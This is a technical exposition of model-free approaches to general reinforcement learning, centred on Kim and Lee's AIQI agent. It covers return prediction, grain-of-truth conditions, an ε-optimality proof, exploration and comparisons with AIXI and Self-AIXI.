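Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

(1 − γ)r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

A single reward may be high or low by chance, and the estimates for s′ may still be poor. Q-learning overcomes both problems by updating the same entry many times, so that chance variation averages out and better estimates spread from later states to earlier ones.

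In a general environment, the state would have to be the full history, so the table would need a row for every history. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are about a million histories of ten steps. The agent passes through only one of them and never returns to it, so it updates each entry at most once. That update helps little, because it relies on the entries for the next, longer history, which the agent has never updated. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent always waits and receives a reward of 0.5 at each step. Every update then moves an estimate towards 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, although the true value is 0.5.

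Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, makes a similar point about the Bellman equations. In a finite Markov decision process, the same values appear on both sides of the equations, so an agent can improve its estimates by substituting them repeatedly. With histories, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left-hand side, which rules out any algorithm that relies on counting visits.

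AIXI can apply what it learned after one history to others because each of its hypotheses covers all histories. A model-free agent has to do this without hypotheses about percepts.

### Treating different histories as one state

*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) proposed an agent that searches for a map from histories to a small set of states. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, for example, the map can keep the current position and discard the earlier moves.

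The agent compares maps by code length, the total number of bits needed to encode the sequence of states given the actions, the rewards given the states and actions, and the map itself. If the states leave out something relevant, the rewards take more bits to encode. If the states include too much, they rarely repeat, and the state sequence takes more bits. With the full history as the state, no state ever repeats and the code fails.

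In Hutter's small example, each observation is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the latest one. His formulas give the following approximate code lengths for 1,000 steps:

| Observations kept in the state | Code length in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 2,015 |
| The last one | 2,036 |
| The last two | 1,096 |
| The last three | 1,279 |

The shortest code keeps the last two observations, which are exactly the ones that determine the reward.

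Once it has a map, the agent counts transitions between states, then plans in the resulting Markov decision process. It still models states and rewards, but not complete percepts. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) points out that Q-learning can replace this planning. The agent would still choose the map by how well it encodes states and rewards. Hutter left open how to search for good maps and whether his criterion was the right one.

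*Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) replaced the code length with a criterion based on action-values, which adds a penalty for the number of parameters to the squared error of Q-learning along the agent's history. A random search proposes maps, and ordinary Q-learning fits the parameters for each one. A map therefore scores well if a small table built on it gives consistent action-values.

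### How much the states have to contain

Hutter's 2014 paper showed that the states do not have to form a Markov decision process, as long as all histories in a state have nearly the same optimal action-values. For each state and action, the proof averages the transition probabilities over the histories in that state. This gives an artificial Markov decision process whose best policy is nearly optimal in the original environment.

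The required number of states has a bound that does not depend on the environment. For returns between 0 and 1, a tolerance of ε and A actions, it is

(3 / (ε(1 − γ)²))ᴬ

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, nine million states are enough for any environment. This is fewer than the number of possible twelve-step histories with two actions and two percepts.

The map that achieves this rounds the optimal action-values and groups histories with the same rounded values into one state. To compute this map, an agent would have to know the optimal action-values, in which case it would not need the map. The theorem therefore shows that a small set of states exists but does not show how to find it.

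Histories grouped into one state must have similar optimal values as well as the same best action, which Hutter shows with an example like this one. Suppose that only the next reward matters. In a poor room, action α gives 1/6 and β gives 0. In a rich room, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2, so α is better in both rooms. But α always leads to the poor room, while β leads to either room with probability 1/2. If the agent treats the rooms as one state and tries each action for a long time, it sees an average reward of 1/6 for α and 1/4 for β, so it wrongly prefers β.

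Hutter left open how to learn a suitable map with guaranteed performance. Some existing algorithms could choose among many candidate maps, with total regret over n steps growing roughly as √n or n^(2/3), depending on the algorithm. But their proofs assume that at least one candidate produces a true Markov decision process. They are also about average reward, whereas his theorems are about discounted reward.

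Hutter also expected Q-learning to converge beyond Markov decision processes. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence when the optimal action-values depend only on the state, though the transitions between states may depend on the whole history. For example, suppose the state is whether a lamp is on, and the lamp lights up only at prime-numbered steps. If the lamp has no connection with the rewards, the optimal action-values can be the same at every step, although the state does not predict the next state. If a lever gives a reward only at prime-numbered steps, the values differ between histories in the same state, and the theorem does not apply.

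This theorem takes the map as given and requires the action-values within a state to be exactly equal. Whether approximate equality is enough remains open, and it may not be, because Q-learning can diverge when it uses approximate values. Kim and Lee see a broader gap in this line of work, which has no theorem covering both how to learn a good map and how well the agent then acts.

### Predicting returns and testing policies

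Compress and Control, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2015, is closer to AIQI. It predicts the distribution of returns under the agent's current policy and uses these predictions to choose actions. According to Kim and Lee, researchers have analysed it only for Markov decision processes whose state the agent can observe. They also describe its method of estimating returns as model-based.

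Optimal direct policy search, proposed by Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2011, learns neither values nor a model. It goes through a list of policies, such as all computable ones, and tests each by interacting repeatedly with the environment. This requires episodes of limited length, after which the environment restarts. An agent behind the bad door never gets a restart, so it cannot test the next policy.

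All these approaches rely on something that repeats, either a state or an entire episode. Like AIXI, AIQI instead uses a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses that each cover all histories, but its hypotheses predict returns rather than percepts.

### Rounded returns

A return is an infinite sum, so the agent never observes one completely. AIQI therefore uses the H-step return, which stops after H rewards:

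Rₜ,ₕ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₜ₊ₕ₋₁)

AIQI rounds the H-step return down to a multiple of 1/M to obtain the rounded return zₜ, where M is the number of levels. With γ = 0.9 and H = 44, the rewards after the first H steps can add at most 0.01 to the full return. With M = 100, rounding removes less than another 0.01, so zₜ is less than 0.02 below the full return.

With two possible rewards, there are up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) different 44-step returns, which rounding reduces to 100. Kim and Lee note that their proof for geometric discounting would also work without rounding, because the number of possible returns is already finite. That number is infinite under some other discount sequences.

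AIQI predicts a probability for each of the M return levels rather than only the average return. The Bayesian mixture requires these probabilities because Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to the observed return. A hypothesis that predicts only an average return of 0.4 does not assign a probability to an observed return of 0.6.

This kind of learning is called Monte Carlo control because the agent learns from returns it has observed. Q-learning combines one reward with its own estimate for the next state. AIQI does not use such estimates as data, so it does not matter that the next history is always new.

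### Why returns arrive late

The agent knows zₜ only after it has received the reward at step t + H − 1. Just before step t, the latest return it knows is zₜ₋ₕ. With H = 44, the 43 returns after that one are still incomplete.

The agent cannot simply record a return at every step and use a sequence predictor to get the next one. Predicting the return zₜ would require having zₜ₋₁ earlier in the sequence, but zₜ₋₁ depends on rewards that have not arrived yet. Predicting percepts avoids this problem because the agent sees each percept immediately after its action.

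AIQI solves the problem by inserting a return only once every N steps, where N is at least H. To predict zₜ, it uses a sequence that contains all past actions and percepts but only the returns from steps t − N, t − 2N and so on. The latest of these returns depends on rewards up to step t − N + H − 1, which is at most t − 1, so the agent already knows every return in the sequence.

A single sequence of this kind gives predictions only at every Nth step. AIQI therefore keeps N sequences, one for each phase, and each has its own predictor. The phase of step t is the remainder when t is divided by N.

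### A short history with H = 2 and N = 3

Let γ = 0.5 and M = 4, and suppose that the first six rewards are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The two-step return is 0.5 times the current reward plus 0.25 times the next one. With these rewards, it is always a multiple of ¼, so rounding changes nothing. The first five returns are

z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = 0.25, z₃ = 0.75, z₄ = 0.5, z₅ = 0.25

The table shows what the agent knows just before each step.

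| Step | Latest reward received | Returns known | Phase | Returns in that phase's sequence | Return to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1 | none | z₁ |
| 2 | r₁ | none | 2 | none | z₂ |
| 3 | r₂ | z₁ | 0 | none | z₃ |
| 4 | r₃ | z₁, z₂ | 1 | z₁ | z₄ |
| 5 | r₄ | z₁ to z₃ | 2 | z₂ | z₅ |
| 6 | r₅ | z₁ to z₄ | 0 | z₃ | z₆ |
| 7 | r₆ | z₁ to z₅ | 1 | z₁, z₄ | z₇ |

At step 7, the agent does not know z₆, because it depends on the reward at step 7 itself. A sequence with a return at every step would therefore have a gap. The sequence for phase 1 has none:

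a₁ z₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ e₃ a₄ z₄ e₄ a₅ e₅ a₆ e₆ a₇

The next symbol is z₇. Each return comes between the action and the percept of its step, because the agent has to predict the return for a given action before seeing the result.

The inserted returns contain no new information, because anyone can calculate them from the rewards in the same sequence. They are included as data for the predictor to predict, so that we can compare the hypotheses with Bayes' rule and apply the merging theorem.

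Because N is at least H, the returns in one phase never share a reward. With N = 3 and H = 2, for example, phase 1 includes z₁, which covers the rewards at steps 1 and 2, and z₄, which covers those at steps 4 and 5, but it leaves out the reward at step 3. Each phase trains its own predictor, so with N = 44, each predictor has received only about 227 returns after 10,000 steps.

In this example, a period of N = 2 would be enough to choose actions, because the sequence at step 7 would contain z₁, z₃ and z₅, all of which the agent knows. The longer period matters for the optimality proof, which relies on what the agent would predict after several possible future steps. With N = 3, the sequence for step 8 contains z₂ and z₅, so before step 7 it lacks only the actions and percepts still to come. The sequence for step 9 needs z₆, which is not yet known. In general, the proof can use predictions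 up to N − H steps ahead.

### The mixture of return-predictors

A return-predictor is a function that takes one of these sequences, ending in an action, and gives a probability to each rounded return. For each phase n, AIQI has a countable class of return-predictors φ with prior weights ωₙ(φ). Its mixture ψₙ is their weighted average, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every return in that phase:

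new weight of φ = old weight × φ(z) / ψₙ(z)

A return-predictor may use any detail of the past percepts, but its weight changes only according to how well it predicts returns. This makes AIQI model-free. AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, have to predict every percept, including observations that make no difference to the rewards.

We write ψ for the N mixtures together, with the phase of the current step determining which one the agent uses.

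### How AIQI chooses an action

At each step t, AIQI does the following:

1. It selects the mixture for the current phase and inserts the known returns into the history.
2. For each action a, it calculates the average predicted return, Q̂(h, a) = Σ z · ψ(z | h, a), with the sum over all M levels.
3. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest Q̂. With probability τ, the exploration rate, it picks an action uniformly at random.
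4. It receives a percept and adds the action and percept to the history.

Suppose that for the action *up*, the mixture assigns probability 0.4 to a return of 0.25 and 0.6 to a return of 0.5. For *down*, it assigns equal probability to returns of 0 and 0.75. The average return is 0.4 for *up* and 0.375 for *down*, so *up* has the higher estimate. If these are the only two actions and τ = 0.1, AIQI chooses *up* with probability 0.95 and *down* with 0.05.

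AIQI predicts returns without simulating futures, so the number of probabilities it needs per step does not depend on the horizon. With two actions and 100 return levels, it needs 200, while a 44-step plan in AIXI has about 3 × 10²⁶ branches. But if the class of return-predictors is large, each of AIQI's probabilities may be impossible to compute.

AIQI predicts the returns from the agent's actual future behaviour, including its later exploration. Kim and Lee describe it as evaluating its policy and improving it at every step. For example, suppose the island from the Self-AIXI example resets every two steps. In this version, staying gives a reward of 0.4 on both steps, while jumping still gives 0, followed by 1 for swimming or 0 for sinking. Let γ = 0.9, H = 2, M = 100 and τ = 0.02.

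Staying has a two-step return of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.076, which AIQI rounds to 0.07. Jumping gives a return of 0.09 if the agent then swims and 0 if it sinks. If the agent is at first equally likely to swim or sink, the average return after a jump is 0.045, so AIQI prefers to stay.

AIQI still jumps at 1 per cent of the starts because it explores. In the water, swimming gives a return about 0.1 higher than sinking. Once the mixture predicts this difference, AIQI swims with probability 0.99, and the average return after a jump rises to 0.0891. Once the mixture predicts this higher return, AIQI prefers to jump. Like Self-AIXI, AIQI first improves its behaviour in the water, which then makes jumping more attractive.

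A return-predictor that averaged over all past jumps would be slow to reflect this change. AIQI's class can include return-predictors that use the whole history, including changes in the agent's own behaviour.

### The grain of truth that AIQI needs

Each phase has one true return-predictor, φ∗. For any history h and action a, it gives the probability of each rounded return if AIQI takes a and then continues to follow its own policy in the true environment μ. AIQI has a grain of truth with respect to μ if, in every phase, φ∗ belongs to the class of return-predictors and has positive prior weight.

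If H were 1, the return would depend only on the next reward, and φ∗ would depend only on the environment. For a longer horizon, φ∗ also depends on the agent's next H − 1 actions. AIQI chooses those actions with its mixture ψ, so ψ helps determine φ∗ through the policy. But φ∗ must already be one of the return-predictors that make up ψ.

As with Self-AIXI's policy class, adding the missing return-predictor afterwards may not help. On the resetting island, suppose every return-predictor in the class is correct about the water but assigns a probability of at most 0.1 to a positive return after a jump. The estimate for jumping is then at most 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, so AIQI jumps only when it explores. After a jump it swims with probability 0.99, which is therefore the true probability of a positive return. The class thus lacks a grain of truth.

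If we add the return-predictor that is correct for this agent, with positive weight, it gains weight until AIQI prefers to jump, because it predicts the returns after exploratory jumps much better than the others. But this also changes the returns from the water, since the two-step return after swimming includes the first reward after the reset. The original agent usually stayed after the reset, which made the return 0.1 + 0.036 = 0.136, or 0.13 after rounding. The new agent usually jumps, which makes it 0.1. The added return-predictor is therefore wrong about the new agent, and the class still lacks a grain of truth.

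A class based on a reflective oracle, which answers consistently about programs that may call the oracle themselves, avoids this problem. Kim and Lee fix one such oracle and let each class contain every return-predictor that a program with access to the oracle can generate. They assume that such a program can generate μ as well. The argument that φ∗ belongs to the class then has three steps:

- A program with the oracle can generate the mixture ψ, as it can for a mixture of environments.
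- Such a program can also carry out AIQI's policy. It uses the oracle to compare the estimates for the actions and tosses coins to explore. The oracle may answer at random if two estimates are equal, which is why Kim and Lee allow AIQI to break ties at random.
- A third program can sample a rounded return after any history and action. It draws a percept from μ, an action from AIQI's policy, another percept from μ, and so on until it has H rewards. The distribution of the result is φ∗.

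The third program runs AIQI, whose mixture includes the third program's own predictions. The oracle keeps the mixture and these predictions consistent. For the resetting island, the mixture therefore already accounts for its own effect on the agent's behavior.

The same construction works for any computable H, M, N and τ. The true return-predictor changes with the agent's policy but stays in the same kind of class. One choice of classes also covers every environment that programs with the oracle can generate, including all computable environments.

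Unlike AIXI, AIQI faces self-reference even when no other agent is present, because the returns it predicts depend on its own future actions.

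## Why AIQI comes within a chosen tolerance of optimal

If AIQI has a grain of truth, Kim and Lee prove that it is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any tolerance ε chosen in advance. With probability one, its optimality gap is in the limit no larger than ε. The theorem requires the following settings, which stay constant over the agent's life:

- The exploration rate τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10.
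- The number of return levels M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)).
- H is the effective horizon for a tolerance η of at most ε(1 − γ)/10.
- The period N exceeds H by at least log(ε/5)/log γ steps, which is how long it takes for γ multiplied by itself to fall to ε/5.

In a March 2026 talk on Kim and Lee's paper, Yegon Kim presented the proof as a sequence of implications. If the agent predicts returns accurately, its action-values are also accurate. It then chooses actions that are nearly the best available if its later behaviour stays the same. An agent that always acts this way is nearly optimal overall.

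### Predicting the results of unusual actions

The merging theorem applies to distributions over whole sequences of data, but AIQI's mixture ψ predicts only the returns. For each phase, the proof therefore compares two distributions over sequences of actions, percepts and returns, neither of which the agent computes. Both take the actions and percepts from the true process, in which AIQI acts in μ, but one takes the returns from the true return-predictor and the other takes them from ψ.

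Since the true return-predictor has positive weight in ψ, the second distribution assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The two distributions therefore merge, meaning that for any β > 0, with probability one, their total variation distance eventually stays below β in all N phases.

This makes ψ accurate on average over the actions AIQI is likely to take. The proof also needs accurate predictions about what would happen if AIQI acted like a better policy for a while. Merging doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for actions with probability zero, which is why AIXI can wait forever in front of the good door. AIQI has no such actions, because it takes each of the A possible actions with probability at least τ/A at every step.

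Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two actions. AIQI then takes any given action with probability at least 0.05, and any given sequence of three actions with probability at least 1 in 8,000. An error of 0.08 in the predictions after those three actions would add at least 0.00001 to the average error, so once the average error is below 0.00001, the error after those actions must be below 0.08.

In general, let any deterministic policy choose the next k − 1 actions, and consider the predicted returns for every possible kth action. The expected error in these predictions, summed over all return levels and all choices of the kth action, is less than

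2β · (A/τ)ᵏ

Each further hypothetical action multiplies the bound by A/τ. For a fixed k the bound still tends to zero, because β can be as small as we like if we wait long enough.

### From accurate estimates to a small gap

AIQI's estimate Q̂ is the average of the predicted rounded returns. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so an error in their probabilities changes the average by no more than the size of that error. Rounding and the cut-off after H steps add an error of less than 1/M + η. Q̂ therefore equals the true action-value under AIQI's own policy π, apart from these errors.

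The next quantity is the one-step gap,

g₁(h) = maxₐ Q(π, μ, h, a) − V(π, μ, h)

This is what the agent could gain by changing only its next action. Except when it explores, AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, so it can only choose badly if its estimates are wrong. If it underestimates the best action by 0.002 and overestimates another by 0.002, it loses at most 0.004. Exploration costs at most τ more, for which the proof allows 2τ. The expected one-step gap is therefore at most

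2 · (prediction error + 1/M + η) + 2τ

(The lemma that Kim and Lee state about the estimates adds up the errors over all actions, which should also multiply 1/M + η by A. The bound above needs the errors for only two actions after each history, so it is correct.)

An agent can have a small one-step gap and still be far from optimal. Suppose an agent on the island from the Self-AIXI example always stays, which is worth 0.5, but in the water would toss a coin between swimming (worth 1) and sinking (worth 0). With a discount factor of 0.9, jumping is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to this agent, so changing only its next action would not help. Its one-step gap on the island is therefore 0, but the optimal value there is 0.9, so its total gap is 0.4. Its one-step gap is 0.5 in the water, where it could swim instead of tossing a coin.

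The proof uses an inequality that looks ahead in this way. Write g(h) for the total gap after history h. Then

g(h) ≤ g₁(h) + γ · (expected total gap after action a and the next percept)

where a is the action whose optimal action-value exceeds its value under the agent's policy by the most. Both action-values include the same immediate reward, which cancels out, and only the discounted gap at the next step remains. On the island, a is jumping, and the inequality gives 0.4 ≤ 0 + 0.9 × 0.5.

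The total gap on the right can be bounded by the same inequality at the next step, and so on. After L rounds, this gives

g(h) ≤ γᴸ + g₁(h) + γ · E₁ + γ² · E₂ + … + γᴸ⁻¹ · Eₗ₋₁

where E₁ is the expected one-step gap after one hypothetical step, E₂ after two, and the last one after L − 1. The first term covers everything beyond the chain, where the gap is at most 1. The hypothetical actions come from a deterministic policy, the one that always picks the action a defined above, so the bound on prediction errors applies to them. AIQI does not have to know this policy or follow it.

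### Why N has to be larger than H

All the predictions in the chain start from what the agent knows just before step t. They can reach at most N − H steps ahead, because the sequences for later steps would need returns that are not yet complete. The chain can therefore cover N − H + 1 steps.

If N were equal to H, the chain would stop after one step and the bound would be γ plus the one-step gap. With γ = 0.9, the bound could then never fall below 0.9. If N is H + 38, the chain covers L = 39 steps and γᴸ is about 0.016.

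The extra steps lengthen the period, which gives each predictor fewer returns to learn from. Only the proof needs these steps, so Kim and Lee set N equal to H in their experiments.

### How the tolerance is used up

The bound on the gap has five parts, each of which takes up at most ε/5:

- the future beyond the end of the chain,
- rounding,
- the cut-off after H steps,
- exploration, and
- the remaining prediction error.

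The discount weights in the chain add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). A loss of 2τ per step from exploration can therefore add up to 2τ/(1 − γ), and the losses from rounding and the cut-off can accumulate in the same way. This is why the settings depend on ε(1 − γ) and not just on ε.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows τ = 0.001 and M = 1,000. The effective horizon for η = 0.001 is H = 66, and the smallest permitted period is N = 104. Rounding, cut-off and exploration each take up at most 2 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.02 of the tolerance ε.

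The table gives the settings for this case and two others. The last column is the distance β that the proof requires between the true and predicted distributions when there are two actions. These values are calculated from the formulas in the proof, and Kim and Lee do not give them.

| γ | ε | τ | M | H | N | Required β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 66 | 104 | about 10⁻¹²⁹ |
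| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 88 | 147 | about 10⁻²⁵⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 917 | 1,307 | about 10⁻¹⁶⁸² |

The tiny numbers come from the factor A/τ. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the probability that AIQI takes a given action can be as low as 1/2,000. The probability that it follows a particular sequence of 39 actions can then be as low as about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁹, in which case even a large error after that sequence would hardly affect its average error.

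For comparison, detecting that a coin's bias is off by d takes on the order of 1/d² tosses, or about 10²⁵⁸ at the precision in the first row. The proof therefore shows that the gap eventually stays within ε but gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

AIQI may learn much faster than these numbers imply, because the proof assumes that the better policy takes an action AIQI regards as inferior at all 39 steps. If it does so at only two steps, the factor is about four million instead of more than 10¹²⁸. No theorem yet shows how often this happens.

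### The grain of truth and the choice of tolerance

The proof uses the grain-of-truth condition only to show that the predictions merge, but every later step depends on that merging. The condition must hold in all N phases and for the exact settings in use. A smaller tolerance requires different values of τ, M, H and N, which change the agent's policy and therefore the returns it has to predict.

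The theorem thus provides a different agent for each tolerance rather than a single agent whose gap tends to zero. The classes based on a reflective oracle at least avoid a new search for suitable hypotheses each time, since they contain the true return-predictor for any computable settings.

### Why constant exploration leaves a gap

AIQI keeps exploring at the same rate even after it has nothing left to learn. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 0 and locks the agent out of all rewards for the next 100 steps. AIQI learns to avoid the second action, but with τ = 0.001 it still takes it with probability 0.0005 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lock-out removes nearly the whole return, so AIQI's value before a lock-out is about 0.995, while the optimal value is 1. AIQI returns to this position after every lock-out, so the gap of 0.005 recurs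 forever.

If the lock-out were permanent, AIQI would trigger it after 2,000 steps on average, however accurately it predicted the danger. From then on its gap would be zero, because no policy could do better. Inq, by contrast, explores less as it has less left to learn.

Letting τ fall to zero over time would remove the recurring loss, but the proof would no longer work. The factor (A/τ)ᵏ would grow as τ fell, and the merging theorem does not guarantee that the prediction error would shrink fast enough to offset this growth.

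A falling exploration rate also has a more basic problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that an agent exploring this way can miss events that become ever rarer, and that such simple exploration is asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments. AIQI's theorem is consistent with this because AIQI explores at a constant rate, which ensures that it tries even a lever that works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. However, the constant rate also means that the gap between AIQI and optimal performance may never disappear.

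The lever example also shows how long "eventually" can be. If AIQI pulls the lever only when exploring, with a probability of 1/2,000 at each opportunity, it needs 2,000 opportunities on average to pull it once, and the 2,000th comes at step 2²⁰⁰⁰.

AIQI shares one advantage with Inq. It decides at each step whether to explore, so it never commits to a long test that would lose reward. Whatever the history, it is unlikely to explore at the next step. The bound can therefore hold at every sufficiently late step, not only on average.

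### Other discount functions

Kim and Lee extend the theorem to discount weights for which the ratio of each weight to the one before has a limit superior below some λ < 1, so that the weights eventually shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step. Geometric discounting meets this condition with λ slightly above γ, and weights that are multiplied alternately by 0.8 and 0.95 meet it with λ = 0.96. The proof is the same, except that λ replaces γ in the conditions on the settings and H has to be large enough for all late steps.

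The condition keeps the effective horizon bounded, so one value of H works for the agent's whole lifetime. Weights of 1/t² do not meet it, because their ratio tends to 1 and the horizon eventually exceeds any fixed H. Inq's proof has a similar restriction.

Leike and colleagues suggested the weights exp(−√t)/√t for connecting optimality in mean with low regret, but these weights fail for the same reason. AIQI's theorem therefore does not cover the kind of discounting for which that connection is most useful.

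### Optimality in the mixture

Kim and Lee show that AIQI also becomes nearly Bayes-optimal, even though it does not use a mixture environment. Let ξ be any mixture over a class of environments in which AIQI is strongly ε-optimal. Then, with probability one, AIQI's value in ξ is in the limit at most ε below the optimal value in ξ.

This difference is at most the average of AIQI's gaps in the individual environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For example, if all the posterior weight remains on three environments and AIQI's gap is at most 0.1 in each, the average is at most 0.1.

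The history comes from a single environment μ, but the theorem bounds the gap in another environment ν only for histories that ν would typically produce. The proof shows that this is enough. If an environment is drawn from the prior and then generates a history, the probability that the environment is ν and that AIQI's gap in ν stays too large on that history is zero. This probability would be positive if ν could keep a positive posterior weight on such histories. So, with probability one, AIQI's gap is small in every environment that keeps its weight, and the other environments have negligible weight.

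The argument applies to any strongly ε-optimal policy, and AIQI satisfies the conclusion simultaneously for every prior with positive weights. Kim and Lee describe this as approximating Bayes-optimality, the defining feature of AIXI. The two agents can still behave differently. With equal weights on the good door and the bad door, AIXI waits forever and receives 0.5 per step, while AIQI with τ = 0.001 opens the door within 2,000 steps on average, even if only by exploring. Behind the bad door AIQI receives nothing, but no policy could do better once there, so AIQI also counts as Bayes-optimal.

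The same reasoning applies to a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows a fixed policy because it expects deviating to lead to hell. AIQI eventually deviates from the policy at random. It then either ends up in hell, where all policies are equally good, or collects evidence that rules hell out.

### Several AIQI agents

The theorem also covers environments that contain other agents, since the game and the other agents' policies together form an ordinary environment for each agent. Kim and Lee apply the theorem to each agent with a tolerance of ε/2. With probability one, each agent's policy is eventually within ε of a best response to the others. Because there are finitely many agents, all of them meet this bound from some step on, so their policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium from the histories they have reached.

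Each agent needs a grain of truth about the returns it gets when playing against the others. All the agents can have one if they share a reflective oracle and if programs with access to that oracle can generate the game.

For any ε, the probability that a given Thompson sampler is within ε of a best response tends to 1, but it may keep deviating by more than ε, though ever more rarely. AIQI agents eventually stop deviating by more than the tolerance their settings were designed for, but there is no such guarantee for smaller tolerances.

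In matching pennies, a player that nearly always chooses predictably can lose nearly every round to a good opponent. AIQI's exploration rate of 0.1 per cent or less is far too low to make it unpredictable. In an equilibrium, most of the players' randomness must therefore come from ties between their estimates, which AIQI may break at random with the oracle's help.

### Repairing Self-AIXI

Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI, which predicts both percepts and its own actions. They change the agent to take a uniformly random action with probability τ, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. They prove that this version is asymptotically ε-optimal, for an ε that depends on τ. They assume that the true environment belongs to the environment class and that the agent's policy, including its exploration, belongs to the policy class. They do not need the off-policy condition.

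Catt and colleagues needed that condition because their proof compares the shortfall after the best action with the shortfall after the agent's own action, and nothing else in the proof limits the shortfall after the best action. The chain of inequalities avoids this comparison by carrying the unknown shortfall forward one step at a time until discounting makes it negligible.

The rest of the argument depends on exploration. In the two-policy example on the island, a jump ruled out the cautious policy, so the agent evaluated jumping as if a coin-tossing policy would choose its next actions. An exploring agent's policy gives every action a probability of at least τ/A, so no action can rule that policy out. If the policy has positive weight, merging eventually makes the agent's predictions of its own behaviour accurate, even after a jump.

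Wyeth had already noted part of this in 2025 for agents whose hardware sometimes changes their actions. He observed that the estimated action-values converge to the true ones if every action always has some fixed chance of happening. The chain of inequalities adds the step from accurate action-values to a nearly optimal policy.

Self-AIXI needs no buffer because it learns each action and percept as soon as they occur. Both of its mixtures are therefore up to date at every step, and merging covers their forecasts for the entire future, so the chain can be as long as the proof requires. The agent also doesn't round its returns or cut them off. The only error left in the limit comes from exploration, and the bound on the gap becomes 2τ/(1 − γ). By this calculation, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Self-AIXI can explore at a rate of 0.005, five times the rate that the theorem allows for AIQI.

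Catt and colleagues set out to show that Self-AIXI becomes as good as AIXI in the mixture. They considered asymptotic optimality too strong a standard, and AIXI itself does not meet it. The new theorem instead shows that the repaired agent comes close to optimal in the true environment, but only because it explores forever. The original agent does not explore, and its convergence to AIXI still depends on the off-policy condition.

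## Model-based and model-free induction compared

AIXI and AIQI both learn with a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses. Hutter describes learning and planning as AIXI's two key elements. AIQI does not need to plan, because its hypotheses directly predict the quantity it maximises. This saves a great deal of computation, but it makes the predictions specific to one policy and one reward function.

The table includes Self-AIXI, which lies between the two.

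| | AIXI | Self-AIXI | AIQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Percepts | Percepts and its own actions | Its own returns |
| How it compares actions | Searches for the best plan | Averages over predicted futures | Reads off the predicted returns |
| What its prior must give weight to | The environment | The environment and its own policy | Its own returns, which depend on both |
| What stays valid if the policy changes | Percept forecasts | Percept forecasts | Only forecasts that do not depend on later actions |
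| What stays valid if the reward changes | Observation forecasts | Observation forecasts | Nothing, in general |

AIXI's grain-of-truth condition refers to AIXI itself only if the environment contains something that predicts AIXI. AIQI's condition always refers to AIQI.

What an agent predicts also affects how hard its learning task is. Suppose two levers always give rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, while a screen shows a sequence that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe. AIXI's hypotheses have to predict the screen, and its forecasts may accumulate about 1,000 bits of error before they become accurate, whereas AIQI's hypotheses can ignore the screen. But AIXI sees a lever's reward immediately, while AIQI has to infer the better lever from delayed, noisy returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present choice of lever changes the return by only 0.02, and later choices can change it by up to 0.18.

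### Learning from another policy's data

So far, AIQI has learned from its own behaviour. In Theorem 4.10, Kim and Lee consider AIQI learning from a history produced by another policy. For any horizon H of at least 2, they construct an environment where AIQI stays far from optimal on such a history, although a self-optimizing policy exists.

Take H = 2, a discount factor of ½ and a tolerance ε of 0.05. The environment consists of two-step episodes. The first step always gives a reward of 0, and the reward at the second step depends on both actions:

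| First action | Second action | Reward at the second step | Two-step return from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.267 | 0.067 |

The old policy picks the first action at random. After action 1, it repeats that action with probability 0.133. The average return after starting with action 1 is therefore 0.133 × 0.25 = 0.033, while starting with action 2 gives 0.067.

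AIQI learns these averages. Kim and Lee assume that its classes contain all computable variable-order Markov models, which predict from a limited amount of recent history. One of these models is correct for the old policy's returns, so merging makes AIQI's forecasts correct too, provided that it rounds finely enough to distinguish 0.033 from 0.067. If AIQI then takes over at the start of an episode, it plays 2 unless it explores.

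The best policy always plays action 1. In the first episode after the takeover, it gets a reward of 1, while AIQI's expected reward is at most 0.4 by the bound in the proof. The second step has a weight of 0.25 in the return, so AIQI's gap is at least 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, three times the tolerance. This bound excludes later episodes, in which AIQI might begin to learn from its own behaviour. If AIQI kept avoiding action 1, the gap would be about 0.24.

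AIQI correctly forecasts that, at the second step, action 1 has a return of 0.5 and action 2 has a return of 0. With an exploration rate of 0.01, it would choose action 1 again with probability 0.995, so starting with action 1 would give it an average two-step return of 0.249. But its forecast for the first step assumes that the old policy will choose the second action. The agent on the island made a similar mistake when it doubted that it would swim, except that AIQI's doubt comes from watching another agent.

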